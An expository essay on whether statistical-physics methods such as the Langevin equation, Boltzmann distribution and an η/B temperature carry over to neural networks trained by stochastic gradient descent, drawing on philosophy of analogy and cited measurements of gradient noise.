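# How trained neural networks differ from physical systems, and which differences stop physics methods from working

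## How networks are trained, and what equilibrium physics assumes

Statistical physics derives the behavior of matter in bulk, such as the pressure of a gas or the magnetism of iron, from the behavior of its many small parts. Physicists have applied its methods to artificial neural networks since the 1980s, and John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for some of that work. The methods are attractive because a network, like a magnet, has a very large number of interacting parts, and researchers want to understand their collective behavior without describing each one. But physicists developed these methods for matter, and each method rests on assumptions about the system. Whether a network meets those assumptions depends on how it is trained.

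### Training a network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output, such as a probability for each of the ten digits the image might show. It computes the output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The whole network can be written as f(x; w), where w is the list of all its weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reduce a deep learning system to four ingredients: this function, a dataset, an objective that measures how well the function does on the dataset, and a rule for changing the weights.

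The objective is usually a training loss, an average of the network's errors over the N examples in the dataset:

L(w) = (1/N) · [l₁(w) + l₂(w) + … + l_N(w)]

Here the loss l_k measures how far the network's output for example k is from the correct answer. A common choice, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that image, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

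Training starts from random weights and lowers L. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the weights should move the opposite way. If they do so continuously and use all the data, the result is gradient flow:

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

Under gradient flow, the loss never rises, because its rate of change is minus the squared length of the gradient. The parameters stop moving only where the gradient is zero.

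Nobody trains a network this way. A computer moves in steps, and an exact gradient would require a pass through the whole dataset for each of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random sample instead, the minibatch. One step is

w(next) = w − η ∇L_B(w)

where L_B is the average loss over the B examples in the minibatch. B is the batch size, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move for a given slope. For one of their experiments Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, trained a small network on 400 images of each handwritten digit with B = 25 and η = 0.01, so that one pass through the 4,000 images took 160 steps. There is an upper limit on η. In a one-dimensional valley of curvature h, each full-data step multiplies the distance to the bottom by (1 − ηh), and once ηh exceeds 2 the weight lands further from the bottom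 each time.

Gradient noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full-data gradient. It averages to zero over all possible minibatches. The covariance matrix C of the single-example gradients measures how much they vary in each direction. If the B examples in a minibatch are drawn independently at random, the noise has covariance C/B, so a batch four times as large halves the typical size of the noise.

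A model with one weight and two training examples shows the effect of this noise. Let the losses on the two examples be l₁ = (w − 1)²/2 and l₂ = (w + 1)²/2, so that the average loss has its minimum at w = 0. Gradient flow stops when it reaches this minimum, but SGD with a batch size of one does not, because l₁ has slope −1 there and l₂ has slope +1. With η = 0.1, the next step moves the weight to 0.1 or −0.1, depending on which example is drawn, and the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum for as long as training continues.

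Many networks are trained with more elaborate rules such as Adam and Muon, which rescale or reshape the step. Theorists mostly study plain SGD. It is simpler, and *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which it performs about as well as the adaptive methods once the batch is small enough.

### A particle in a heat bath

The physical system that most resembles SGD is a small particle in a liquid. The molecules of the liquid strike it from all sides, and it jitters. In 1908 Paul Langevin split their effect in two, a steady friction that slows the particle and a rapid random force that keeps it moving. When friction is so strong that inertia does not matter (physicists call this the overdamped case), the position x of a particle with energy E(x) obeys a short equation. In units that set the friction coefficient and Boltzmann's constant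 to one, the Langevin equation is

dx = −∇E(x) dt + √(2T) dW

The first term is the force, which pulls the particle toward lower energy. The second represents the random kicks, which over a short time τ displace the particle in each direction by a random amount with mean zero and variance 2Tτ, where T is the temperature.

Where will such a particle be after a long time? No one can predict the path, but the probability p(x) of finding the particle at each place follows an exact equation, the Fokker–Planck equation. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive the answer from it in a few lines. Probability flows from place to place like a fluid, and two effects drive the flow. The force carries probability downhill, which contributes a current −p∇E. The kicks spread probability from crowded places to empty ones, which contributes −T∇p. If the distribution no longer changes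 and the particle cannot wander off to infinity, the total current has to vanish:

−p∇E − T∇p = 0, and therefore p(x) ∝ exp(−E(x)/T)

(Zero current is guaranteed only in one dimension. In more dimensions currents could in principle circulate, but for this force and this noise the zero-current solution satisfies the equation.) The result is the Boltzmann distribution. It is useful because a physicist who knows the energy function and the temperature can calculate averages without following the dynamics. In a valley of shape E = hx²/2, for example, the position has variance T/h. If two states differ in energy by T, the lower one is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the higher, whatever lies between them.

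A distribution is stationary if it has stopped changing. Equilibrium is stricter because it also requires detailed balance. Berger (2009), in *Derivation of the Langevin equation from the principle of detailed balance*, states this condition for a particle that hops between neighboring sites of a lattice: in equilibrium, hops from site i to site i + 1 are exactly as frequent as hops back. A stationary state only requires that as much probability enters each site as leaves it. For example, if a constant force pushes a particle around a ring of sites, the particle eventually becomes equally likely to be at any site, so the distribution is stationary, but the particle keeps circling in one direction. *Structures of nonequilibrium fluctuations* (2010) gives the calculation for a case of this kind, with a uniform distribution and a constant, nonzero current. The positions of many such particles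 at one moment would look like equilibrium, so detecting the circulation requires observing the particles over time.

Some physicists define equilibrium by the Boltzmann distribution, and others define it by zero probability current. According to *Approach to equilibrium and non-equilibrium stationary distributions of interacting many-particle systems* (2020), the two definitions are equivalent for overdamped systems only when the friction is symmetric, meaning that motion in direction 1 causes as much drag in direction 2 as motion in direction 2 causes in direction 1. Without that symmetry, a system can have the Boltzmann distribution while probability still circulates, so a test for detailed balance, which requires zero current, is stricter than a test for the Boltzmann distribution.

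### What the Boltzmann distribution needs

The derivation above assumed that the force on the particle was the slope of an energy function. It also assumed that the kicks were equally strong in all directions and at every place, so that one number, T, described them. Finally, it assumed that the particle had enough time to settle.

Detailed balance can hold even when the kicks are not uniform. Berger allows a particle to respond more readily to force in some directions than in others. If Γ_j is the response in direction j, so that the drift is −Γ_j times the slope, then detailed balance requires kicks of variance 2TΓ_jτ in that direction. Real matter meets this condition because the same molecules cause both the friction and the kicks. The response can also vary from place to place if the equation of motion includes an extra drift toward places where Γ_j is larger. Plain SGD, however, multiplies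 every component of the gradient by the same η. Because its response is therefore the same in all directions and at every point, detailed balance requires its noise to be uniform too.

*Introduction to the dynamics of disordered systems* (2022) splits the initial distribution into components that decay at different rates. The slowest rate, λ₁, sets the relaxation time 1/λ₁, and the Boltzmann distribution is a good description only after several relaxation times. This may take very long, because the particle moves from one valley to another only when a series of random kicks happens to carry it over the barrier between them. When the noise is uniform, the average wait grows as exp(ΔE/T), where ΔE is the height of the barrier, so raising a barrier from 10T to 20T makes the wait about 22,000 times longer.

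The weights must also not wander off to infinity. If a valley stays flat without end, the factor exp(−E/T) does not shrink along it and no Boltzmann distribution exists. Helias and colleagues add weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero and which many engineers also use. It adds a term proportional to the squared length of w to the energy, so the energy eventually rises along the valley.

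To compare SGD with the Langevin equation, one counts each step as a stretch of time η. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review of the field, give the resulting approximation for small learning rates:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^½ dW

The training loss replaces the energy, and the covariance matrix C(w) determines how large the random kicks are in each direction. If C were the same in every direction and at every w, the long-run distribution would be a Boltzmann distribution with a temperature proportional to η/B. The example with two opposed parabolas meets this condition, because C equals 1 everywhere. According to formulas from Ignashin and colleagues for a one-weight quadratic loss, the weight's long-run variance at η = 0.1 is 0.050 under the Langevin approximation and 0.053 under the actual SGD steps.

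Researchers can also impose the textbook conditions by adding random noise of equal strength in all directions to every full-data step. In the limit of small steps, the weights then obey the Langevin equation. Much of the equilibrium theory of networks, taken literally, describes this procedure. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) analyzes training in this idealized form and lists two differences from ordinary SGD: time is continuous, and the noise is uniform, whereas minibatch noise varies with direction and position in weight space. Helias and colleagues also work with Langevin training, and they treat the trained network's weights as having reached equilibrium.

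### The dictionary

Comparing the two equations shows how to translate between the fields. Huang and Deng give this translation in a table, and the version below keeps their pairs but explains them in plainer words.

| In a network | In physics | Sense of the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Energy | The weights with the lowest loss correspond to the ground state, the state of lowest energy |
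| Weights | Microscopic variables, such as spins | Their values together make up the state of the system |
| Gradient noise | Effective temperature | More noise means wider exploration |
| Flat minimum | Basin of high entropy | Very many nearby weight settings have almost the same low loss |
| Sharp minimum | Metastable state of low entropy | Few settings have low loss, and noise drives the weights out sooner |
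| More weights than the data require | Thermodynamic limit | Fluctuations vanish and averages describe the system |
| The size at which a network can first fit all its training data | Phase transition | Behavior changes in kind on either side |
| The passage from weights that barely move to neurons that specialize | A crossover that resembles symmetry breaking | Neurons that began statistically alike take on different roles |

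A spin, in the second row, is a tiny magnet inside a material, and physicists often simplify it to an arrow that points up or down. The row can be read in two ways, and the equations are the same for both. One treats each weight as a spin or particle and the network as a material made of many of them, which is useful for questions about averages over many weights. The other, which Feng and Tu use, treats the whole list w as the position of a single "learning particle" in a space with one dimension per weight. This is useful for questions about paths and valleys.

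The rows on flat and sharp minima depend on entropy, which measures how many states share roughly the same energy. At a temperature above zero, a system's probability of being in a valley depends on the valley's width as well as its depth, because a broad valley holds more states than a narrow one. Under the Boltzmann distribution, if one valley has a tenth of the curvature of another, its relative probability rises by a factor of √10 for each direction in which it is flatter. Over ten directions the factors multiply to 100,000, which is enough to outweigh a considerable difference in depth.

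In the thermodynamic limit, the number of particles grows without bound while the density stays fixed. In a gas of n independent molecules, the relative fluctuations of the total energy shrink as 1/√n, and for the roughly 10²² molecules in a liter of air they are too small to notice. This is why a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, describe the gas. Simon and colleagues compare this limit to theories of networks with infinitely many neurons per layer or infinitely many layers. They also compare gradients to the fields that carry forces, and minima of the loss to the equilibria of physical systems.

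Huang and Deng caution that the loss in their table is not strictly an energy function, since it depends on the data and can change when the training procedure changes. Ignashin and colleagues argue that each SGD step follows a definite slope in a landscape that changes with each minibatch. They would replace the picture behind the table, in which random kicks drive a particle through a fixed landscape. In the two-parabola example, the weight moves toward 1 or −1, and only the choice of parabola is random.

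### Where networks and matter may part ways

Noise is the most obvious place where the analogy between training and a particle moving in a liquid can fail. The noise from the liquid's molecules does not depend on the particle's energy landscape, whereas gradient noise comes from the same examples that define the loss, and it can vary with direction and with the current parameter values.

A gas in a sealed box can be left until it reaches equilibrium, but a training run ends when the engineers stop it, often after they have changed the learning rate several times. Even a run that reached a stationary distribution might not be in equilibrium, because it might have currents, like the particle on the ring.

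The valleys and barriers in a network's loss landscape may also be arranged differently from those in the energy landscapes of the disordered magnets that physicists can solve. Those magnets have random interactions with simple statistics, whereas the loss depends on the network's architecture and on training data such as photographs or text.

In physics, a continuous symmetry of the laws of motion implies a conserved quantity. For example, energy is conserved because the laws stay the same over time. This argument assumes continuous time, but SGD updates the weights in discrete steps. Networks also get their symmetries from their design, whereas physicists discover nature's symmetries by experiment and can't choose them. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, and engineers can build in other symmetries, such as making the output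 shift along with the input image.

The same contrast holds for the system as a whole, since people design networks, select their data and discard the versions that fail. Design helps theorists because, as Simon and colleagues point out, the equations of motion are known exactly, and anyone can record every weight and gradient during training, which no one can do for the molecules of a gas. But the networks that theorists study may change as soon as engineers find something better.

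The remaining difference concerns scale. Atoms are so much smaller than a bar of iron that physicists can summarize them with a few numbers. Their most systematic method for exploiting such gaps in scale is the renormalization group, which removes fine detail step by step. Language and images have structure at many sizes, from letters to chapters and from edges to whole scenes, so it is not obvious where the fine detail ends.

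## What two systems must share for a method to carry over

Whether a physics method works on a network depends on whether the network shares the particular properties the method needs, so a list of differences between networks and matter cannot settle the question. Water and steel are very different, yet engineers can work out the stress in a twisted bar by measuring the flow of water in a model, because equations of the same form describe both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this as an example of an analogy that supports firm predictions, within the limits of the idealized equations. Other analogies have failed even though the things compared look much more alike.

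### The proposal for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues make the broadest recent claim that deep learning resembles physics. They argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and that it will be a kind of mechanics, which they call learning mechanics. The theory would describe training through a few aggregate quantities, such as the loss, and predict their values in typical cases. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence and pair each with a practice from physics. The table below gives some of their examples.

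| Line of evidence | In deep learning | In physics |
|---|---|---|
| Models that theorists can solve exactly | Deep linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear functions | The harmonic oscillator, the hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely many neurons per layer, or infinitely many layers | The thermodynamic limit |
| Simple empirical laws | The loss falls as a power of network size, amount of data and computation | The laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm |
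| Study of the system's settings | Rules for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider | Scaling analysis, as with the Reynolds number that predicts turbulence in a pipe |
| Behavior common to many systems | Different architectures learn similar internal representations | Unlike materials behave identically near certain phase transitions |

These similarities are more between the two sciences than between the systems they study. Physicists and network theorists both solve simple models first and take limits, but so do economists. Simon and colleagues write that "the systems under study are very different" and base the comparison on the general ground that both sciences study movement and interaction, so they may share some features. They also want the theory to include the conditions under which it stops applying, and they expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

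Even when a practice carries over, its details may need to change. Theorists who make a network infinitely wide must also decide how quickly its initial weights shrink as it widens. If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the hidden neurons keep responding to the data almost exactly as they did at the start, although the network's output changes during training. If they shrink in proportion to 1/width, the hidden neurons adapt to the data, as most tasks require. The first limit is easier to solve, but it leaves out this adaptation, which is much of what theorists wanted to explain. Theory built on the second limit lets engineers tune a learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one.

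*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to the proposal, finds the case that some theory exists stronger than the case that it would be broad or useful. It argues that work in learning mechanics has mostly reproduced phenomena researchers already knew about. The review counts the rules for scaling learning rates as an exception, but adds that researchers could have found them by experiment or from toy models. If that is right, the results so far are only weak evidence that the similarity to physics was responsible for them.

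### Formal and material analogy

Much of the philosophical vocabulary for reasoning by analogy comes from Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), which compares a familiar system with one under investigation. The positive analogy consists of the properties that both systems are known to have, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of properties of the familiar system that the other may or may not share, and predictions come from these. If the familiar system is a particle in a liquid and the other is a network under SGD, the downhill drift and the random kicks belong to the positive analogy. The dependence of SGD's kicks on the weights belongs to the negative analogy. Whether the weights end up in a Boltzmann distribution was at first part of the neutral analogy.

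Hesse also separated formal analogies from material ones. Two systems are formally analogous if the same mathematics describes both, and materially analogous if they share properties or causes. Many arguments use both kinds. Joseph Priestley knew that gravity obeys an inverse-square law and that such a law implies zero force inside a hollow, uniform shell. Because there is no electrical force inside a charged shell, he argued in 1769 that electricity obeys an inverse-square law too. The shared mathematics of the shell is a formal analogy. Priestley's contemporaries also thought of both gravity and electricity as forces acting at a distance, and this material analogy gave them a reason to expect similar laws.

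Some known differences weaken an analogy more than others. In Hesse's example, someone argues that the Moon has people because the Earth does. The argument is weak if the Moon differs from the Earth in ways that would prevent people from living there, such as its lack of air. A difference in color would not weaken the argument.

The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. In the simplest argument by analogy, we infer that one thing has property P because it shares property M with another thing that has P. Many false conclusions fit this pattern. Sound waves and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, which they called the ether. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so scientists inferred that heat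 was a substance whose total amount never changes. Joule and others later showed that heat and work convert into each other. Philosophers have added conditions to the simple pattern, but Norton thinks no set of conditions will cover every case. In his view, an inference is justified by a fact about the particular subject, and scientists have to establish that fact by investigation.

The heat example also shows why an analogy can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. The fluid picture correctly describes how heat spreads through an iron bar, because no heat turns into work there and the total stays the same, but it gives wrong answers about an engine, where some heat does turn into work. Similarly, the water model works for the twisted bar because the stress in the bar obeys, at least approximately, the equation that the engineers use for the water. On Norton's view, a theorist who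 assigns a temperature to a network needs a fact of this kind, namely that the network's noise meets the conditions under which temperature has its usual consequences.

### A method that moved from magnets to particles

Fraser (2022), in *Justifying the use of purely formal analogies in physics*, argues that a likeness in mathematical form can be enough when the aim is to find a method. Her example is the renormalization group, which Kenneth Wilson developed for magnets near the critical temperature, below which iron can magnetize spontaneously. In 1974, Wilson and John Kogut applied it to quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, in which important quantities kept coming out infinite. They started from the Ising model, a grid of spins, and matched its parts to those of a particle theory on a grid.

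| Magnet | Particle theory |
|---|---|
| The spin at each grid point | The value of a quantum field at each grid point |
| Space | Space and time together |
| The correlation between two distant spins | The propagator, roughly the probability that a particle travels from one point to another |
| The correlation length grows without bound | The grid spacing shrinks to zero |

Time is not another direction in space, so the second row needs an extra step. Wilson and Kogut replaced the time t with −it, where i is the square root of −1. The propagator and the correlation then have the same formula, apart from a constant factor.

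The last row pairs two different operations. The correlation length is the distance over which spins tend to align. When a magnet approaches its critical temperature, this length grows while the atoms stay the same distance apart. In the particle theory, the particle's mass determines the corresponding length, so physicists keep it fixed and make the grid finer. In both cases the correlation length grows relative to the spacing, and the calculation depends only on the ratio of the two.

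Wilson and Kogut obtained a procedure for constructing particle theories with finite propagators that physicists could try on other theories, but the physical interpretation did not carry over. Heating a magnet changes its correlations, whereas no physical process makes the grid of a particle theory finer. Fraser (2018), in *The development of renormalization group methods for particle physics*, uses the grid spacing to show how such differences prevent an interpretation from carrying over. The spacing in iron is the real distance between atoms and affects how the spins fluctuate, but physicists introduced the spacing in the particle theory to make the calculation manageable. The method's success therefore gives no reason to think that space consists of separate points.

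Fraser accepts that the two systems share something physical, since both have a scale and each looks similar at different scales. But she points out that the argument never uses this similarity, and that researchers have applied the same mathematics in economics, where a shared physical property is unlikely. She also says that a purely formal analogy can make a method worth trying but can't show that any fact about the first system holds for the second. Her dispute with Norton is therefore smaller than it seems. His theory concerns evidence, and Fraser suggests that this case may fall outside it because the analogy with magnets was never evidence about particles.

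A formal analogy can also lead to a successful theory. Fraser argues this in *The non-miraculous success of formal analogies in quantum theories* for the Higgs model of particle physics, which physicists developed from models of superconductors. The model's success did not show that the vacuum is made of the same stuff as a superconductor. Likewise, a physics method's success in predicting something about networks does not show that networks have a temperature or an energy in the physical sense.

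For magnets and fluids, physicists know exactly what two systems must share for at least one kind of prediction to carry over. Below its critical temperature T_c, a liquid is denser than its vapor, and near T_c the difference shrinks in proportion to |(T − T_c)/T_c|^β. Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, explains that β is about 0.33 for fluids, for the magnetization of magnets with a single preferred axis, and for the degree of order in certain alloys. Renormalization group calculations show that if the interactions have a short range, β depends only on the number of dimensions of space and on how many numbers it takes to describe the quantity that vanishes at the transition. The critical temperature also depends on other details of the material, and is 17 °C for xenon and −229 °C for neon.

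Networks also have common features, but theorists have no comparable list of details they can ignore. Simon and colleagues cite many cases in which networks with different designs learn similar representations. They also note that nobody fully knows how widely this holds, and that the answer depends on how researchers measure similarity.

### From magnets to a memory network

The Ising model has also moved into the study of neural networks. Physicists invented it in the 1920s to explain magnetism, but quantum mechanics later contradicted its account of where magnetism comes from. Rodriguez notes that physicists now use it purely as a mathematical device for studying phase transitions. In 1982 John Hopfield used closely related mathematics to describe memory. In *Magnets, Spins, and Neurons* (2014), the philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers use this history to argue that what moves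 between fields is a "model template", a mathematical structure together with a general idea of what it describes. In this case, the structure describes the collective behavior of many interacting parts.

In Hopfield's network, each neuron i has a state s_i of +1 or −1, like a spin. The weight w_ij measures how strongly neuron j influences neuron i, and no neuron influences itself. Neurons update one at a time, and each takes the sign of its total input, the sum of w_ij s_j over all j. Hopfield gave the network an energy:

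E = −½ · (the sum of w_ij s_i s_j over all pairs i, j)

If w_ij = w_ji, an update never raises this energy, so the network eventually stops changing. Hopfield chose the weights so that the stored patterns lie at low points of E. A network that starts from a damaged copy of a pattern will then usually restore it, if it doesn't store too many patterns.

In a magnet, the condition w_ij = w_ji holds automatically because two spins share a single interaction energy. It need not hold for neurons, since one cell can influence another strongly and receive little influence in return. Treating neurons like spins therefore requires assuming that their connections are symmetric.

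### Three verdicts

We can use Hopfield's argument to sort the differences between networks and matter into three kinds. The first kind is harmless, meaning that the derivation never used the missing property. For example, neurons are not magnetic, but no step of the argument depends on magnetism.

A method counts as repaired if its derivation used the missing property but a stated change restores the conclusion. Suppose a network has two neurons, with w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = 0.5. The original argument requires equal weights, so it does not apply. But each neuron still copies the other, and the energy E = −s₁s₂ never rises, so the network must settle.

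A method is blocked if its derivation used the missing property and nobody knows a substitute. For example, if two neurons have the asymmetric weights w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1, the first copies the second, while the second takes the opposite state to the first. When they update in turn, they cycle through all four combinations forever. No energy function can fall at every step of a cycle, so a method that needs such a function can't be repaired here. In other cases, the conclusion of a blocked method might still be true, but researchers would have to establish it another way.

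When an assumption behind a method fails, a conclusion still carries over if it didn't depend on that assumption. Checking this means finding where the derivation uses the assumption, and the answer can differ from one conclusion to the next. The Langevin equation assumes infinitely small steps, for example, whereas SGD takes finite ones. In the earlier example with two parabolas and a batch size of one, each SGD step multiplies the weight's average position by 1 − η. The average therefore approaches zero for any learning rate between 0 and 2, as the Langevin equation predicts. The equation gets the variance wrong, however, because it gives η/2 when the correct value is η/(2 − η). At η = 1 it predicts 0.5, but the true variance is 1. Replacing the formula fixes the method in this case. Above η = 2 the fluctuations grow without limit, so no stationary distribution exists and any method that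 starts from one cannot be used.

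## Minibatch noise as a temperature

The ratio of the learning rate to the batch size, η/B, can serve as a temperature if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point in parameter space. Measurements on networks contradict this assumption, but only some uses of η/B depend on it.

### Where η/B comes from

One step of SGD moves the weights by −η∇L(w) plus a random kick with covariance η²C/B. If each step counts as a stretch of time η, a short time τ contains τ/η steps. As long as the gradient and C barely change during those steps, the downhill moves add up to −τ∇L. The covariances of independent kicks also add up, to (τ/η) · (η²C/B) = τ(η/B)C. If many kicks contribute and no few of them dominate, their sum is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of a single kick. A continuous process with this drift and this spread obeys the stochastic equation for SGD:

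dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(η/B) C(w)^½ dW

If the noise is uniform, C is a constant c times the identity matrix, and the kicks have variance (ηc/B)τ in each direction. For the particle in a liquid the variance was 2Tτ, so the two equations coincide if T = ηc/(2B), and the weights settle into a Boltzmann distribution:

p(w) ∝ exp(−L(w)/T) = exp(−2B·L(w)/(ηc))

Doubling the learning rate would double the temperature, and so would halving the batch size.

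This view spread through a few papers in 2017 and 2018. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) and *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski et al., 2017) approximate the loss near a minimum by a quadratic function and obtain a Gaussian distribution of weights around it. *Three Factors* also derives the covariance of minibatch noise, as does *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2018).

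### A different temperature in each direction

Near a minimum at w = 0, the loss above its lowest value is approximately ½wᵀHw, where H is the curvature matrix. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weights. The drift pulls the weights toward the minimum, which shrinks Σ at the rate HΣ + ΣH, while the noise widens it at the rate (η/B)C. In a stationary state the two rates are equal:

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C

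If the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions, each direction can be treated separately. In a direction with curvature h and noise strength c, the variance of the weights is ηc/(2Bh). A particle in equilibrium at temperature T would have variance T/h, so this direction behaves as if its temperature were ηc/(2B).

A common approximation sets C = H, which makes the temperature ηh/(2B). For η = 0.1 and B = 100, a steep direction and a flat one compare as follows:

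| | Steep direction | Flat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature h | 10 | 0.1 |
| Temperature ηh/(2B) | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Variance of the weights, η/(2B) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Variance if both had temperature 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Equilibrium requires equal temperatures, but here the two differ by a factor of 100. (If the noise and the curvature have different principal directions, unequal temperatures also drive circulating currents.) The weights spread no further in the flat direction than in the steep one. This undermines the argument that SGD prefers flat minima because a Boltzmann distribution gives more probability to wide valleys, although SGD may prefer them for other reasons.

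Why should noise resemble curvature at all? Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive the connection for a squared-error loss, l = (f − y)²/2, where f is the network's output and y the correct value. The gradient for one example is (f − y)∇f, so its contribution to C is (f − y)²∇f∇fᵀ, or 2l∇f∇fᵀ. Near a minimum, the large curvatures in H come from the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples. If the size of an example's error is uncorrelated with its ∇f∇fᵀ, one can average the two factors separately, which gives

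C(w) ≈ 2L(w)H

The noise is therefore strongest in the steep directions, and it fades as the loss falls. Mori and colleagues tested the step that separates the averages, using a network that learned to classify 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection as even or odd. The exact and approximate matrices had similar eigenvalues throughout training, except for the very smallest. In two larger image networks, the total noise was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early on.

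Cross-entropy requires a different argument, which supports C = H only as a useful approximation. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) explains that theory predicts a noise matrix C similar to the curvature matrix H when the network's outputs closely match the labels, but that even a slight mismatch can in principle destroy the similarity. The paper cites measurements that found a close match between C and H in a convolutional image network and a reasonably good one in a transformer, the design behind language models.

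The noise differs in strength between directions whether or not that approximation holds. In a small network with 900 weights, Feng and Tu found 90% of the noise variance in about 110 directions, whereas uniform noise would need 810. The total noise was much stronger during the fast early phase of training than later, but its relative distribution over the directions hardly changed.

### How far the weights wander

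Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that weights fluctuated more in steep directions than in flat ones, the opposite of what should happen in equilibrium. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on MNIST, with batch size B = 50 and learning rate η = 0.1. After the loss had nearly stopped falling, they tracked the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers for ten epochs (passes through the training data). They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the weights moved most. For each direction, they computed the variance of the weights and the flatness F, defined as the width of the region in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the solution.

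The variance fell roughly as 1/F⁴, so a direction twice as flat had about a sixteenth of the variance. Curvature is proportional to 1/F² here, so the variance would grow as F² at equilibrium and would be the same in every direction if C = H. Feng and Tu attribute their result to differences between minibatches. Each minibatch has its own loss function with its own minimum, and it pulls the weights toward that minimum less strongly in flat directions. Their theory based on this idea gives 1/F², a weaker dependence than they measured, and they suspect that its simplifying assumptions cause the discrepancy.

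Kühn and Rosenow propose another cause, correlations between the kicks. The derivation of the stochastic equation assumed independent kicks, but engineers usually shuffle the data and go through every example once per epoch. If the weights hardly move during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the kicks in that epoch sum to zero. Any two of them are therefore slightly anti-correlated, with correlation −1/(M − 1) for M minibatches per epoch.

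In a steep direction this makes little difference, because the effect of a kick fades after about 1/(ηh) steps, long before the epoch ends. In a flat direction the effect lasts long enough for later kicks to cancel it. Kühn and Rosenow calculate that the usual variance formula holds for curvatures above 3(1 − β)/(ηM), where β is the momentum, the fraction of each step carried over into the next. Below this value, the variance is proportional to the curvature if C is proportional to H.

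They tested the calculation on LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, using CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. With β = 0.9, M = 1,000 and η = 0.0007 during the measurement, the crossover lies at a curvature of about 0.43. They recorded 20,000 steps and measured the variance along the 5,000 directions of largest curvature. Below the crossover, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. Above the crossover, it followed the usual formula. Their formula predicts a 62% smaller fluctuation of the loss in these directions than a theory of equal variances does.

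Kühn and Rosenow attribute the different results of Feng and Tu to the method of analysis. Principal components are computed from the recorded path, and over a short recording a slow drift can look like a fluctuation. Kühn and Rosenow avoided this problem by taking their directions from the curvature matrix. But their recording was also fairly short, since it covered 20 epochs and the effect of a kick on the weights in flat directions lasts about seven. They also had to subtract a steady drift, which means the weights had not fully settled.

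The dispute is over how unequal the temperatures are, and a single temperature fails either way. If temperature is the variance times the curvature h, Kühn and Rosenow's formulas make it proportional to h in steep directions and to h² in flat ones. Using a separate temperature for each direction fixes the calculation of fluctuations near one minimum, but it doesn't provide the single number needed to compare the probabilities of different minima.

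### Fluctuation and response

Physicists can also measure a temperature by giving a system a weak push and comparing its response with its spontaneous fluctuations. In equilibrium, this comparison gives the same T for every quantity and every time span, a result called the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. In *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Mignacco and Urbani (2021) made the comparison for a one-layer network that has to separate two clouds of random points, by solving equations that become exact as the numbers of weights and examples grow without bound.

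When there were too many points for the network to separate perfectly, plain SGD reached a stationary state, and the measured temperature was the same over all time spans. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a tenth of the examples in each minibatch, the temperature was 0.015. A system out of equilibrium can therefore still have a well-defined effective temperature. But this was an easy test because the points in each cloud scatter equally in all directions, whereas the loss of a trained deep network is very steep in a few directions and almost flat in many others.

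The temperature rose with the learning rate, as the η/B formula predicts, but it was highest at an intermediate batch size. This doesn't count against the formula, because Mignacco and Urbani add up the errors in a minibatch instead of averaging them, so a smaller batch also produces a weaker gradient. If each example enters a minibatch with probability b, then for fixed weights the variance of the summed gradient is proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero when b is 0 or 1.

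When the network could fit every point, the loss and all its gradients vanished, so training stopped and the temperature fell to zero. Most deep networks are overparameterized in this way. To measure the noise in this case, Mignacco and Urbani trained two copies from the same initial weights on different random minibatches and recorded how far apart they ended up.

### Escaping from a minimum

The Arrhenius law from physics fails for SGD at a minimum where every example has zero loss. SGD has no noise there, so the weights can never leave. Under the law, they would leave after a finite average wait that grows as exp(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the loss barrier and T is a temperature assumed to be uniform.

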